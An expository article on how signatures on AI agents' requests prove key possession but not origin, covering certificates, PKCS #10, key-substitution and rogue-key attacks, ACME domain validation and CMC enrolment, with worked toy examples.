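# Proof of possession and proof of origin in signed requests from AI agents

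## Keys, signatures and the parties behind an AI agent

Proof of possession is evidence that whoever produced a digitally signed message could use a particular private key, a secret value used to make signatures. Proof of origin is evidence that the message came from a particular named party, such as a person or a company. A valid signature provides proof of possession, but proof of origin also requires evidence of whose key it is and who could use it.

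The difference between proof of possession and proof of origin matters for AI agents because they increasingly deal with parties they don't know. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a large language model inside software that repeatedly plans a step, acts through the available tools and observes the outcome. Some organisations run agents only on systems they control. Others, Reid and colleagues write, have agents that meet unknown counterparties on the open internet. A website that receives a signed request from such an agent can check the signature at once and still not know who is behind the request or what they want.

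### Key pairs and signatures

Software generates a private key and a public key together, as a key pair. The owner signs with the private key and keeps it secret, but anyone may have a copy of the public key and use it to check the signatures. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US federal standard, approves three signature techniques, of which RSA is the easiest to follow with small numbers.

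Signing starts with a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a digest of fixed length. Finding two messages with the same digest is computationally infeasible, so the digest can stand in for the message. An RSA public key is a pair of numbers $(n, e)$ and the private key a pair $(n, d)$, where $n$ is the product of two secret primes. To sign a digest $h$, the signer computes

$$s = h^d \bmod n,$$

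the remainder after dividing $h^d$ by $n$. The recipient hashes the message as it arrived, computes $s^e \bmod n$ and compares the two results.

With $n = 33$, $e = 3$ and $d = 7$, suppose a message has a digest of 4. The signer computes $4^7 = 16384$, which leaves remainder 16 on division by 33, so the signature is 16. The recipient computes $16^3 = 4096$, which leaves remainder 4. This matches the digest, so the check succeeds. If someone alters the message in transit so that its digest becomes 5, the check fails. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and use the factors to work out $d$, so real keys are far larger. NIST requires an $n$ of at least 2,048 bits, which is more than 600 decimal digits. The approved formats also pad the digest before the arithmetic.

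Signature verification takes a message, a signature and a public key, and returns yes or no. It does not use anyone's name. A yes means that the message has not changed since it was signed and that the signature was made with the matching private key. According to NIST, a no means only that the signature does not verify for that data under that key, and does not show whether the data is correct.

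Verifying a signature doesn't depend on when the message arrives, either. Shirey (2007) notes in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* that data with a verified origin may have been created at any time in the past. Someone who captures a signed message can therefore send it again, which is called a replay. The signature will still verify, so the recipient needs another check, such as an expiry time, to reject the replay.

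### Certificates and bearer tokens

The usual way to attach a name to a key is a certificate, a data file that contains a public key and its owner's name, with a certification authority's signature over both. A certification authority is an organisation that issues certificates, either as a business or for its own staff and machines. The recipient checks the signature with the authority's public key, but then needs to know that this key belongs to the authority. Another certificate can confirm that, and the chain of certificates ends at a key the recipient already trusts, for instance one that came with a web browser.

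The signature on a certificate is as mathematically sound as the signature on any other message, but the certificate's value as evidence about a name depends on what the authority did before signing. NIST's standard does not cover systems for certifying credentials. Ellison and Schneier (2000), in *Ten Risks of PKI*, complained that vendors had oversold public-key infrastructure, the system of authorities and certificates, as the answer to many network security problems.

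Many programs identify themselves with a bearer token, a string of characters, instead of a key pair. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) describes the use of these tokens in OAuth, a common system for giving one application limited access to an account held elsewhere. Anyone who has the token gets the access, without having to demonstrate a cryptographic key. Because the program sends the token itself each time, a thief who copies it can do everything the rightful holder could. A program that signs its requests instead sends a signature made with its private key, and never sends the key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, a specification from the IETF, the main standards body for the internet, combines the two methods by tying a token to a public key, so that a stolen token is useless without the private key.

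Agents often use the weaker sort of credential. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports, secondhand, that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as separate identities. An API key is usually a secret string that a program sends with its requests, rather than a cryptographic key. When several agents share one, the receiving site cannot tell apart the agents or the people behind them.

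### Possession without origin

NIST gives an example of proof of possession without proof of origin. A stranger generates a key pair, signs a message and claims to be the President of the United States. The recipient checks the signature with the public key that came with the message, and the check succeeds. This proves that the signer could use the matching private key, but it doesn't prove origin, because nothing ties the key to the President. A longer key or a better algorithm would not help, because, as NIST observes, forging a signature in this situation only requires claiming a false identity.

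NIST accordingly separates *verification*, which is the arithmetic, from *validation*, which also requires several assurances. Before accepting a signature as valid, the recipient needs assurance that the signatory is who they claim to be, that the public key is mathematically sound, and that the signatory possessed the private key at the time of signing. Elliptic-curve schemes add a check of their shared parameters. Barker's *Recommendation for Obtaining Assurances for Digital Signature Applications*, the companion document on methods, also lists possession of the key and identity of its owner as separate items. The abstract of the NIST standard is less careful and presents signatures as a way to authenticate the signatory's identity, which is true only once the recipient has these assurances.

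The reverse failure occurs when an authority checks an applicant's name but does not ask for evidence that the applicant holds the private key. The applicant may then obtain a certificate for somebody else's public key and claim that person's signed messages as their own. Certificate requests, most of which use the PKCS #10 format, carry a signature to prevent this.

Even when a certificate is correct, the party it names may not be the party that signed. NIST defines the owner of a key pair as the entity authorised to use the private key, but anyone able to use that key, such as an employee, a burglar or a company that stores it for the owner, can produce signatures that look exactly like the owner's. The key holder is whoever can make the private key produce signatures, and the named party is the person, company or domain that the credential names. NIST touches on this problem when it allows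 a trusted party to generate a key pair on the owner's behalf, because that party knows the private key and others have to trust it not to pose as the owner.

Shirey's glossary makes a related distinction between two kinds of non-repudiation, which is protection against a sender who later denies having sent something. Technical non-repudiation is the assurance that a signature that verifies under a public key was made with the corresponding private key, which a computer can check. Legal non-repudiation concerns how well one can establish who possessed or controlled that private key, which may require access logs and witnesses.

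Shirey's glossary also requires more of proof of origin than a website usually needs. It defines the term as evidence that the recipient can show to a third party in a dispute. A site deciding whether to answer a request only needs evidence that convinces the site itself.

### One booking and the companies behind it

Suppose a customer uses a travel company's app to request a hotel room in Lisbon for two nights. The request goes to an AI travel agent that the company bought from a developer. The company gave the agent access to the booking tools and set its spending limits, which makes the company the agent's operator. The developer built the agent on a language model from another firm, the model vendor. The travel company also rents a web browser for the agent from a hosting platform that runs browsers for hundreds of clients. The agent uses that browser to send a signed request to a site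 that sells hotel rooms.

Any of several parties might have made the signature, and verifying it gives the same result whichever one did. The private key may sit on the travel company's servers, the developer may keep one key for all the companies that use its product, or the platform may sign everything that leaves its browsers. In the last case the platform is also an intermediary, a party that forwards, alters or signs requests between the agent and the receiving site.

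The principal is the party on whose behalf the action takes place. In the booking, the customer is the principal if the travel company only arranges the purchase. If the travel company buys rooms in its own name and resells them, it is the principal in relation to the shop, and its dealings with the customer are separate. The software can be the same in both cases.

Several of these words have other meanings in the technical literature. In Shirey's glossary, an operator is a person with authority to direct selected functions of a system, and a principal is an identity that a user claims when logging in. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) is the current draft of Web Bot Auth, a scheme for signing automated web requests. It defines "agent" as the program that constructs the request, such as a browser, and "user" as the human or machine that initiates the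 request through it. Under these definitions, the agent in the Lisbon booking is closer to the platform's browser than to the product the developer sells.

### From the message to the principal

To get from the signed request to the customer, the shop has to make four connections, and each one needs evidence of its own.

1. *Message to key.* The signature is the evidence, and the shop can check it alone. It has to assume that the private key has not leaked, and it has to rule out a replay by other means.
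2. *Key to name.* The shop needs a binding, that is, a checked statement that the key belongs to a name. A certificate can provide one. So can a key directory, a file of public keys that an agent service publishes at a web address, in which case the name is that address or its domain. The evidence is only as good as the check behind it.
3. *Name to legal person.* A domain or a brand cannot pay a bill or appear in court. To find the company behind the travel app's domain, the shop needs something like a company register or a signed contract. Two firms may also trade under nearly the same name.
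4. *Legal person to principal.* Even if the shop knows for certain which company it is dealing with, it does not yet know for whom that company is acting. That takes a statement of delegation from the customer, or records that the travel company is willing to produce.

Strong evidence at one point does not make up for a gap at another. The platform might hold its key in highly secure hardware and have a certificate in its correct legal name, even though the customer never asked for a room. Or the customer's written authority might be genuine, but the request might come from someone who copied it. Meunier and Major state that, in their own mechanism, a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent", or about whether the agent is benign or the request authorised.

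The shop also cannot treat the agent as the responsible party. AI agents have no legal personhood, as Otsuka and colleagues put it, and any standing an agent has comes from a human or an organisation.

### Whose agent is this?

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four things that people conflate as an AI system's identity: the trained model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority delegated to it. In the Lisbon booking, the model traces to the model vendor, the configuration to the developer and the travel company jointly, the process to the hosting platform, and the delegated authority to the customer. All of these are correct answers to "whose agent is it?", and the shop may want different ones at different times.

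| Answer | When the shop would want it |
|---|---|
| The model vendor's | To report a fault that turns up in agents from many developers |
| The developer's | To get a defect in the travel agent fixed for every company that uses it |
| The travel company's | To apply terms of service, grant a discount or complain about conduct |
| The platform's | To slow or block a flood of requests at the machines that send them |
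| The customer's | To put a guest's name on the room, take payment and handle a refund |

The same ambiguity existed before anyone signed requests. Sites have long sorted automated traffic by IP address, but Meunier and Major note that an address on a cloud platform has layers of ownership. The platform that owns the address publishes it, and a service that rents the machine publishes it again as its own. Little connects that second listing to the company running the service.

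Blocking abuse is the least demanding use of a signature, because the shop only needs to recognise a sender that misbehaved before, without knowing its name. Meunier and Major make this continuity the first objective of their protocol. But a sender with a bad record can easily discard its key pair and generate a new one, so recognition works better for letting known good senders in. Blocking the whole platform is harder to evade, but it also shuts out other clients who did nothing wrong.

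To honour a contract, the shop must know who owes the price of the room and who may cancel, and a stable key does not establish either. If the travel company has an account with the shop and has agreed in writing to pay for any request signed with its key, the shop can leave it to the travel company to identify the customer. Without such an agreement, the shop also needs evidence about the customer.

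Liability is the most demanding purpose because several parties may be responsible at once. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous AI agents, and that the EU's AI Act classifies risks without assigning responsibility when a delegated agent exceeds its mandate. Ordinary law still applies to the companies around the agent, but the shop has to work out which of them to pursue. If the agent books twenty nights in Lisbon instead of two, the developer may have shipped a defect, the travel company may have set the spending limit too high, or the customer may have typed an extra zero. The shop could receive the same request with the same signature in all three cases.

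## What the signature on a PKCS #10 request proves

An authority usually has to certify the travel company's name and key together before a hotel site can connect them. To request the certificate, the company sends its name, its public key and a signature made with the matching private key. The signature provides proof of possession of the private key, but it doesn't show that the name is true, because the requester chooses the name and supplies the key for checking the signature.

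The PKCS #10 request format comes from RSA Laboratories. Nystrom and Kaliski (2000) describe version 1.7 in *PKCS #10*, published as RFC 2986. The RFC is an informational memo rather than a standard, but enrolment still often depends on the format, according to Housley (2025) in *An Attribute for Statement of Possession of a Private Key*.

### The fields and the check

A request has three parts: a block of information, an identifier for the signature algorithm, and a signature over the block. The block has four fields. Housley gives a sample request from a person called Alice, with these contents:

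| Field | Purpose | Alice's request |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Version number of the syntax | 0, the only value that version 1.7 allows |
| Subject | The name to go on the certificate | Alice, Herndon, Virginia, US |
| Public key | The key to certify, with its algorithm | A 97-byte elliptic-curve key |
| Attributes | Optional further information | Her e-mail address and the permitted uses of the key |

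Alice's software must turn these fields into bytes before signing them. It uses the Distinguished Encoding Rules (DER), which encode each item as a type, a length and a value. The version number becomes the three bytes 02 01 00 in hexadecimal, which means an integer, one byte long, with the value 0. The country code becomes 13 02 55 53, which means printable text, two bytes long, with the letters U and S. DER allows only one encoding of each value. It derives from looser rules, under which two programs could encode the same name in different bytes, compute different digests and get different results when verifying the signature. Alice's encoded block is 271 bytes long, and the whole request is 393.

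Let $v$ be the version, $N$ the subject name, $pk$ the public key and $A$ the attributes. The requester encodes the block and signs it with the private key $sk$:

$$m = \mathrm{DER}(v, N, pk, A), \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, m).$$

The recipient reads $pk$ out of $m$ and accepts the signature if

$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk, m, \sigma) = \text{yes}.$$

All the inputs to the signature check come from the request itself. The code that van Brouwershaven contributed to Go's *crypto/x509* library passes only the request's algorithm, encoded block, signature and public key to a general verification function. In the same library, checking who issued a certificate also requires the issuer's certificate.

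### A valid signature under a false name

Suppose the travel company's legal name is Example Travel Ltd, and a stranger wants a certificate in that name. The stranger generates an RSA key pair with $n = 55$, $e = 3$ and $d = 27$, writes "Example Travel Ltd" in the subject field and puts the public key $(55, 3)$ next to it. If the encoded block has a digest of 8, the signature is

$$8^{27} \bmod 55 = 2.$$

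The authority takes $(55, 3)$ from the request, computes $2^3 = 8$ and finds that the signature verifies.

Now suppose the stranger fills in a second request truthfully, and its digest is 27. The signature on this one is 3, and $3^3 = 27$, so it verifies too. The stranger can produce a correct signature for any name. The check would only catch someone who changed the name after the stranger signed.

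An authority that only verified signatures would therefore give the stranger a certificate in the company's name. Nystrom and Kaliski also require the authority to authenticate the requester, but they do not specify how, and authorities have their own procedures. A website that takes an AI agent's public key from the agent's own request and checks nothing further makes the same mistake as an authority that only verifies signatures.

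### Copied requests

None of the four fields holds a date, the name of the authority or a random challenge from the authority, so a request from 2019 still verifies today, at any authority, no matter who sends it. A former contractor who kept a copy of Example Travel's request could submit it to an authority that the company has never dealt with.

The contractor would not gain much. Changing the name would invalidate the signature, and a certificate for the unchanged request would pair the company's real name with its real public key, whose private key the contractor cannot use. But the authority knows only that someone could use the private key at an unknown time in the past. It cannot conclude that the person submitting the request has the key, which the company may since have destroyed.

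One optional attribute is misleadingly named "challenge password". The requester can later use this password to ask for the certificate to be revoked, but it does not show that the request is recent. Nystrom and Kaliski leave the list of attributes open, so an authority could define one to hold a random value. Asokan, Niemi and Laitinen note in *On the usefulness of proof-of-possession* that this typically requires an additional exchange of messages, because the authority has to send the value before the requester can sign. Timestamps avoid the exchange but require synchronised clocks.

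An earlier format had date fields, but the dates were arbitrary and so no better as evidence. Kaliski (1993), in *Privacy Enhancement for Internet Electronic Mail*, described a request in the form of a self-signed certificate and suggested midnight on 1 January 1970 for both the start and end dates. The issuer field held the requester's own name. The requester also signed a harmless text, such as "Hello world!", so that the authority could return it in an ordinary e-mail with the new certificate. PKCS #10 dropped the dates, the issuer and the text to keep requests short, which mattered to authorities that accepted them on paper.

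### The attack that the signature prevents

According to Note 2 of RFC 2986, the signature is there to stop a party from having someone else's public key certified as its own. Suppose a rival company, Other Travel Ltd, fills in a request with its own true name and Example Travel's public key, which anyone can obtain. An authority that checked only names would find nothing wrong. If it issued the certificate, every signature Example Travel made would also verify under a certificate in the rival's name. Requiring the request to be signed prevents this, because the rival does not have the matching private key.

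Nystrom and Kaliski call the ability the rival would gain "minor". The rival could pose as the originator of messages that Example Travel had signed, but could not sign new ones or decrypt messages meant for Example Travel. They add that the attack matters only if the rival does not know the message and the signed part does not identify the signer.

Suppose Example Travel writes to a hotel, "We offer €95 a night for forty rooms in June." It signs the text, encrypts the text and signature together, and sends the result alongside its certificate. A rival intercepts the message but cannot read it. The rival replaces Example Travel's certificate with its own and forwards everything to the hotel. The hotel decrypts the message, checks the signature against the key in the rival's certificate, and concludes that the offer came from the rival. If the hotel then replies to the rival that €95 is too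 low for forty rooms, the rival learns a competitor's confidential bid. Asokan and colleagues describe a general version of this attack, which they credit to Michael Waidner.

If the rival already knew the offer, it could write an identical one and sign it with its own key, so the false certificate would give it no advantage. If the signed text had included the words "from Example Travel Ltd", the hotel's software could have compared them with the name on the certificate and rejected the message. The rival could not have removed the words without invalidating the signature.

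Kaliski wrote almost the same sentences as Note 2, including the word "minor", in 1993 for a secure e-mail system, and put them under the heading of security considerations. In the 2000 document they are a note in the overview, and the security considerations section only refers readers to the rest of the memo. The assessment of the risk thus predates most of today's uses of certificates.

### Should authorities require proof of possession?

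Asokan and colleagues, who worked at Nokia, found that standards for public-key infrastructure required proof of possession without properly explaining the threats it guards against. They looked into this because a mobile-phone standards group was considering sending certificate requests over a channel with very little capacity, so every bit in a request needed a justification.

They found that the value of the proof depends on what people use the signatures for. If signatures only make commitments, someone who obtains a certificate for another person's key becomes liable for whatever that person signs, so an attacker has little to gain. The attack is dangerous when a signature supports a claim, such as authorship of a message or a right to some benefit. Even then, it fails if the signed text names the sender and the recipient's software compares that name with the certificate.

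In theory, the proof could also protect an applicant if an attacker replaces their public key before the request is sent. Asokan and colleagues thought this scenario unrealistic, because the attacker would have to be able to change the public key on the applicant's device but unable to insert a private key or interfere with the signing software. An attacker with full access could install a whole key pair and sign the request correctly.

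They concluded that a well-designed application doesn't need authorities to check possession, but that authorities should do it anyway because many existing applications are badly designed. They were surprised that PKCS #10 made the attack sound minor but still made the signature mandatory. They also identified a use that the requirement prevents. Alice might want a certificate that lets Bob's key spend money from her account, as a surprise gift, but she can't get it if Bob has to sign the request. They did not consider this a serious loss, since other kinds of delegation token could do the same job.

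Someone who receives a certificate and relies on the authority has no simple automatic way to find out whether it asked for proof of possession, because certificates have no standard field for this. Asokan and colleagues therefore advised designers to assume that the authority did not ask, and to put the sender's identity and the context into the signed data.

Some keys, such as those used to agree on an encryption secret, cannot sign their own certificate requests because they have no signing function. Housley's standard of October 2025 lets an applicant who already has a certificate for a signing key use that key to sign the request instead. The request contains a statement, without proof, that the applicant holds the new private key, and the authority checks the signature with the key from the older certificate rather than the key in the request. The authority may accept the statement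 only if its policy allows it. Housley forbids the method for signature keys, which can sign their own requests, and warns that someone who takes control of the older signing key could also make the statement.

### Key substitution

In a key-substitution attack, an attacker who sees another party's signature can sometimes construct a new key pair under which that signature also verifies. *Key Substitution in the Symbolic Analysis of Cryptographic Protocols (extended version)* (Chevalier and Kourjieh, 2007) explains that the intruder can then claim to have issued the signed message, even though the intruder only made the key pair afterward. A signature scheme can allow this and still meet the standard definition of security, which only requires that nobody can forge signatures under the victim's public key.

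In the small RSA example from the previous section, the signer used the public key $(33, 3)$, and the signature on a digest of 4 was 16. Suppose an attacker wants 16 to be a valid signature on a different message, with a digest of 5. Ayer (2015), in *Duplicate Signature Key Selection Attack in Let's Encrypt*, gives a crude method in which the attacker creates a key with $e = 1$ and $n$ equal to the signature minus the digest, here $16 - 5 = 11$. Then $16^1 \bmod 11 = 5$, and the signature verifies. Careful software would reject this key because a signature should never be larger than $n$, but Go's RSA code accepted such keys at the time.

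A more patient attacker can find a key that looks normal to software. With $n = 11 \times 19 = 209$ and $e = 31$,

$$16^{31} \bmod 209 = 5.$$

The matching private exponent is 151, so the attacker has a working key pair. At realistic key sizes, the attacker chooses an $n$ for which the exponent is easy to find. The attacker can then sign a certificate request with the new private key, and the authority will correctly conclude that the attacker possesses that key.

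Ayer found that this attack worked against a draft of ACME, the protocol that the certification authority Let's Encrypt uses to issue certificates automatically. To show control of a domain, an applicant signed a statement with its account key and published the signature in the domain's DNS records, which only the domain's administrator can edit. An attacker could take a signature that a domain's owner had already published and construct an account key that made it valid for the attacker's own statement. The server would find that signature in the DNS and treat it as published by the attacker.

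Nothing in this attack was secret, so it does not fit Note 2's condition that the attacker must not know the message. The signature was valuable because of where it was published. Adding a name to the signed statement would not have helped, because the attacker wrote its own statement and could have put its own name in it. Ayer reported the flaw to the protocol's designers in August 2015, in *Signature misuse vulnerability in draft-barnes-acme-04*. The report blamed an assumption that a signature identifies one public key and one message, and proposed publishing the account's public key or a hash of it. The designers adopted a hash of the key plus a random token. Browsers did not yet trust Let's Encrypt at the time of the report, so the public certificate system was never at risk.

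Whether an attacker can do this depends on the signature scheme. *Seems Legit* (Jackson, Cremers and colleagues, 2019) lists both common forms of RSA signature and the older DSA scheme as vulnerable. Ed25519, a widely used elliptic-curve scheme, is not vulnerable. ECDSA, another elliptic-curve scheme, is safe if everyone uses the same base point, a parameter fixed in advance, but not if each signer can specify its own.

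Jackson and colleagues also used an automated tool to find a known attack on STS-MAC, a protocol that two parties, say Anna and Ben, use to agree on a shared secret. Their model assumes that the authority checks possession before it issues certificates. The attacker waits for Anna to send her last signed message to Ben. It constructs a key pair under which her signature verifies, obtains a certificate for it and passes the message on as its own. Ben now believes that he shares the secret with the attacker, but he shares it with Anna. If he encrypts a message with the secret, Anna will think he meant it for her.

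### Rogue keys in joint signatures

Proof of possession matters more for some multisignature schemes, in which several parties sign the same message and combine their signatures into a single short one. Ristenpart and Yilek (2007), in *The Power of Proofs-of-Possession*, analysed a scheme by Alexandra Boldyreva in which each party has a secret number $x$ and a public key $g^x$. The value $g$ is public and belongs to a mathematical group where nobody can feasibly work out $x$ from $g^x$. A party's signature on a message $M$ is $H(M)^x$, where $H$ is a hash function with outputs in a related group. The parties multiply their signatures to get the combined signature, and the verifier multiplies their public keys and checks the combined signature against the result.

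Suppose Example Travel has the public key $g^x$. An attacker picks a number $s$ and announces the public key

$$\frac{g^s}{g^x} = g^{s-x}.$$

The product of the two public keys is $g^s$. Because the attacker knows $s$, it can compute $H(M)^s$ alone for any message $M$. The result verifies as a joint signature by both parties, even if Example Travel has never seen $M$. If $x$ is 7 and $s$ is 10, the attacker's public key is $g^3$, but the attacker does not know that its private key is 3 because it does not know $x$.

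It might seem that a certificate request would expose the attacker, who has no private key to sign it with. Ristenpart and Yilek showed that the simple PKCS #10 kind of proof doesn't work here if Example Travel will sign messages that the attacker chooses. The attacker encodes its rogue public key as a string $r$, and asks Example Travel to sign $r$ as an ordinary message. It receives $H(r)^x$ and computes

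$$\frac{H(r)^s}{H(r)^x} = H(r)^{s-x},$$

which is exactly the signature that the holder of the rogue private key would have made. Having the authority send a random challenge does not help, since the attacker can ask Example Travel to sign that too.

The remedy is to use one hash function for proofs of possession and another for ordinary messages, so that a signature on an ordinary message can't be used to build a proof. Ristenpart and Yilek proved that, with this change, an attacker who obtains $q$ signatures from the honest party has a chance of forging a joint signature at most about $2.7(q+1)$ times the chance of solving a related problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. Earlier security proofs for the scheme had assumed that everyone proves to the authority that they know their secret key, which is a stronger test than authorities apply in practice. Some other multisignature schemes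 resist rogue keys without such a check, though one by Mihir Bellare and Gregory Neven needs several rounds of communication between the signers.

A simpler version of the trick also works against ordinary certificate requests. If Example Travel runs a service that signs any bytes a client sends, Other Travel can send it the encoded block of a request containing Other Travel's name and Example Travel's public key. The service returns a valid signature, and Other Travel then has the request that Note 2 was meant to prevent. A possession check therefore shows that the private key was used to sign the request, but not whether the requester controls the key or only found a way to have it used.

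### Requests as evidence of a leaked key

A request can also prove that a key has leaked, since anyone who can use a private key can make a valid request. Suppose a researcher finds Example Travel's private key in a public code repository. The researcher can create a request with the company's public key and the words "this key is compromised" in the subject field, then sign the request with the leaked key. The authority checks that the public key matches the one in the certificate it issued, and verifies the signature. It doesn't need to know who the researcher is, and the researcher doesn't have to send the private key to anyone.

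The wording of the subject field matters because requests have no date or addressee. If authorities accepted any valid request as evidence that a key was compromised, someone could submit a copy of Example Travel's original request and get a good certificate revoked. The company would not normally sign a request declaring its own key compromised, and if it did, the authority would have good reason to revoke the certificate anyway. To check whether the reporter can use the key now, an authority can ask them to sign a request with a random value in the subject field.

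A report of a compromised key can affect more than one certificate. According to the authority's account in Mozilla's *Let's Encrypt*, an incident report about late revocations, Let's Encrypt at the time responded to e-mailed reports of a compromised key by blocking the key from future certificates and revoking the other certificates that used it. This is sensible if the key has leaked, but it is a hazard for websites that deliberately share one private key, because the operator of any one of them can produce the evidence needed to have the others' certificates revoked. In 2021 a contributor named jcj disclosed, in another incident report titled *Let's Encrypt*, a revocation bug that could allow denial of service against websites that reuse private keys widely.

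## How a certification authority ties a key to a requester

When Example Travel Ltd sends a certificate request, Nystrom and Kaliski require the authority to authenticate the requester and verify the signature on the request. Every authority verifies the signature in the same way, but authentication methods differ widely, and the name on the certificate is only as reliable as the authentication method. A public authority may check only that the requester can edit a website, while a company's internal authority may ask for a password that it handed out with a laptop.

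An authority can perform both checks correctly and still issue a bad certificate. If Other Travel Ltd authenticates itself and then submits a request that Example Travel signed, the authority has good evidence of Other Travel's identity and of Example Travel's possession of the key, but no evidence that Other Travel holds the key. An enrolment method must therefore also ensure that the same party proved both its identity and its possession of the key.

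### Domain validation with ACME

The most common certificates on the public web are domain-validated, meaning the authority has checked that the requester controls a domain name. *Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME)* (Barnes, Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues, 2019) describes a protocol that automates this check. Before ACME, applicants typically pasted a PKCS #10 request into an authority's web page and followed written instructions. In the designers' informal tests, this took website administrators one to three hours.

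If Example Travel wants a certificate for exampletravel.example, its software goes through these steps:

1. *Account.* The software generates an account key pair and asks the authority to open an account. It signs this message and all later ones with the account's private key. Contact details are optional.
2. *Order.* The software lists the domains it wants on the certificate. The authority replies with challenges, each containing a random token.
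3. *Challenge.* The software joins the token to a hash of the account's public key and publishes the result, either at a set path on the domain's web server or, hashed once more, in the domain's DNS records.
4. *Validation.* The authority fetches the published value and compares it with the value it computed itself.
5. *Certificate request.* The software generates a second key pair and makes a PKCS #10 request for it, signed with the second private key. It sends the request inside a message signed with the account key.
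6. *Issuance.* The authority checks the request and issues the certificate, which the software downloads.

The string in the third step is

$$\text{token} \;\|\; \text{"."} \;\|\; \mathrm{SHA256}(\text{account public key}),$$

where $\|$ means joining the parts end to end, and the hash is written out as text. The token must contain at least 128 bits of randomness, so nobody can guess it and publish the answer in advance.

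The hash of the account key stops the duplicate-key attack that Ayer found in the early draft, and also an attack by an intermediary between the applicant and the authority. Some authorities put another company's servers in front of their own to handle traffic. If that company were dishonest, it could discard Example Travel's order and send the same order signed with its own account key. It would pass the authority's challenge back to Example Travel, which would publish the token on its website. If the published value were only the token, the authority would find it and conclude that the intermediary's account controlled the domain. With the hash included, the published value contains the hash of Example Travel's account key, which does not match the intermediary's, so the authority's check fails. Someone watching the exchange can copy the value but cannot use it with another account.

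The message that delivers the certificate request carries two signatures, made with different keys. The inner one, on the PKCS #10 request, is proof of possession of the key that will go on the certificate. The outer one shows that the request came from the account that passed the challenge. The outer message also contains a one-time value and the web address it is meant for, which make up for the lack of a date and addressee in the PKCS #10 format. A former contractor with an old copy of Example Travel's request can't use it here without an account authorised for the domain.

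The authority must also refuse the request unless it lists exactly the same domains as the order. This stops Other Travel from submitting Example Travel's request through its own account, because the signed request contains a domain that Other Travel's account is not authorised for.

Barnes and colleagues forbid using an account key as a certificate key. A web server uses its certificate key when strangers connect to it, and some of them may find a way to make it sign data they have chosen. If the same key controlled the account, the authority might accept the signed data as instructions. Theft of an account key is also more serious than theft of a certificate key, because the thief can order new certificates under authorisations the company has already obtained, revoke existing certificates, and replace the account key to lock the company out.

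### Domain control and company identity

For a domain-validated certificate, the authority only has to verify that the requester has effective control of the domain. Barnes and colleagues attribute this rule to the Baseline Requirements of the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body of certification authorities and browser makers. They add that the authority need not try to verify the requester's real-world identity. The certificate therefore ties the key to whoever could change the website or DNS records of exampletravel.example when the authority checked. It doesn't show that Example Travel Ltd owns the domain, or that a company of that name exists.

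A fraudster who registers example-travel.example, with a hyphen, can get a certificate for it without deceiving the authority, because the fraudster does control that domain. Barnes and colleagues mention comparing names with lists of known phishing domains as one further check an authority might need to make, but a newly registered domain is unlikely to be on such a list.

Control of a domain may also extend to people its owner did not intend. If ordinary users of a web server can write to the folder that holds challenge responses, any of them can get a certificate for the whole site. If the owner redirects all requests for unknown pages to another domain, that domain's operator may be able to answer the challenge, because the authority can follow redirects. A company that has outsourced its website or DNS has no defence within ACME against the provider, because the provider's version of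 the site "is the real thing" to the outside world, as Barnes and colleagues write.

An outsider may be able to pass the check by interfering with the network. Someone who can feed the authority false DNS records can redirect its query to their own server, and someone who can divert internet traffic may be able to do the same. Barnes and colleagues recommend that authorities query from several points on the network, since many such attacks affect only part of it.

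ACME also doesn't require a person to take part. Barnes and colleagues point out that software can even accept the authority's terms of service. An AI agent with permission to edit a company's web server could therefore obtain a certificate for the company's domain by itself, and the certificate would look the same as one an administrator had ordered.

Two other types of certificate, organisation-validated and extended-validation, are meant to include a check of who the requester is in the real world. An authority can do this check outside ACME and then link the result to an ACME account through external account binding. The authority gives the company it has checked a secret key and an identifier for that key. When the company's software opens an ACME account, it uses the secret key to compute a check value over the account's public key. The authority recomputes the value and, if the two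 match, can treat the account as belonging to that company. The hotel site gets more from such a certificate because the authority has evidence about a company as well as a domain.

### Joining identity and possession in CMC and EST

Companies and governments that run their own authorities often need to certify staff or devices that have no domain name. *Certificate Management over CMS (CMC)* (Mandel and Turner, 2026) defines the current version of an enrolment protocol for this purpose, replacing RFC 5272. CMC separates proof of possession from proof of identity, which it defines as the client proving to the server that they are who they say they are. An applicant may send a bare PKCS #10 request only if the authority does not need proof of identity with it. Otherwise, the applicant puts the request in a larger signed or authenticated message.

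An applicant without a certificate can prove its identity with a shared secret, which the authority delivers beforehand by some other route. The applicant uses the secret to compute a message authentication code (MAC), a check value that only someone with the secret can produce. If $s$ is the secret and $H$ a hash function, the proof of identity is

$$w = \mathrm{MAC}(H(s), \text{requests}),$$

where "requests" means all the certificate requests in the message, encoded exactly as sent. The authority computes the same value and compares.

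This proves that someone with the secret assembled the message, but a dishonest applicant could include a request that somebody else signed. For example, applicants might leave the name field blank for the authority to fill in. Other Travel could then obtain a blank-name request that Example Travel has signed, put it in its own message, and compute $w$ with its own secret. The authority would recognise Other Travel's secret, find a valid signature on the request, and issue a certificate with Other Travel's name and Example Travel's public key, which the signature on a PKCS #10 request is supposed to prevent.

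Mandel and Turner describe three ways to join the two proofs. In the first, the applicant chooses a random value $R$, preferably at least 512 bits long, and computes

$$\ell = \mathrm{MAC}(K(s), R),$$

where $K$ derives a key from the secret. It puts $\ell$ among the attributes of each certificate request before signing the request, and sends $R$ in the outer message. The authority checks that every request contains the right $\ell$ for the applicant's secret. Other Travel can no longer reuse Example Travel's request, because it would have to insert a value based on its own secret, and that would invalidate Example Travel's signature.

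In the second, simpler way, the authority assigns a name to each secret and tells the applicant both. Every request made with that secret must contain exactly that name, and the authority must reject any that doesn't. Support for this method is optional, though Mandel and Turner expect many systems to use it. The third way relies on a certificate the applicant already holds. The applicant copies the name from the old certificate into the new request, signs the request with the new key, and signs the whole message with the old key.

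The methods based on a secret work only if the right party received it. Mandel and Turner's specification does not cover how the secret is delivered. If an authority reads out a secret to anyone who phones and claims to work for Example Travel, it will certify a stranger's key under the company's name, even though every cryptographic check succeeds.

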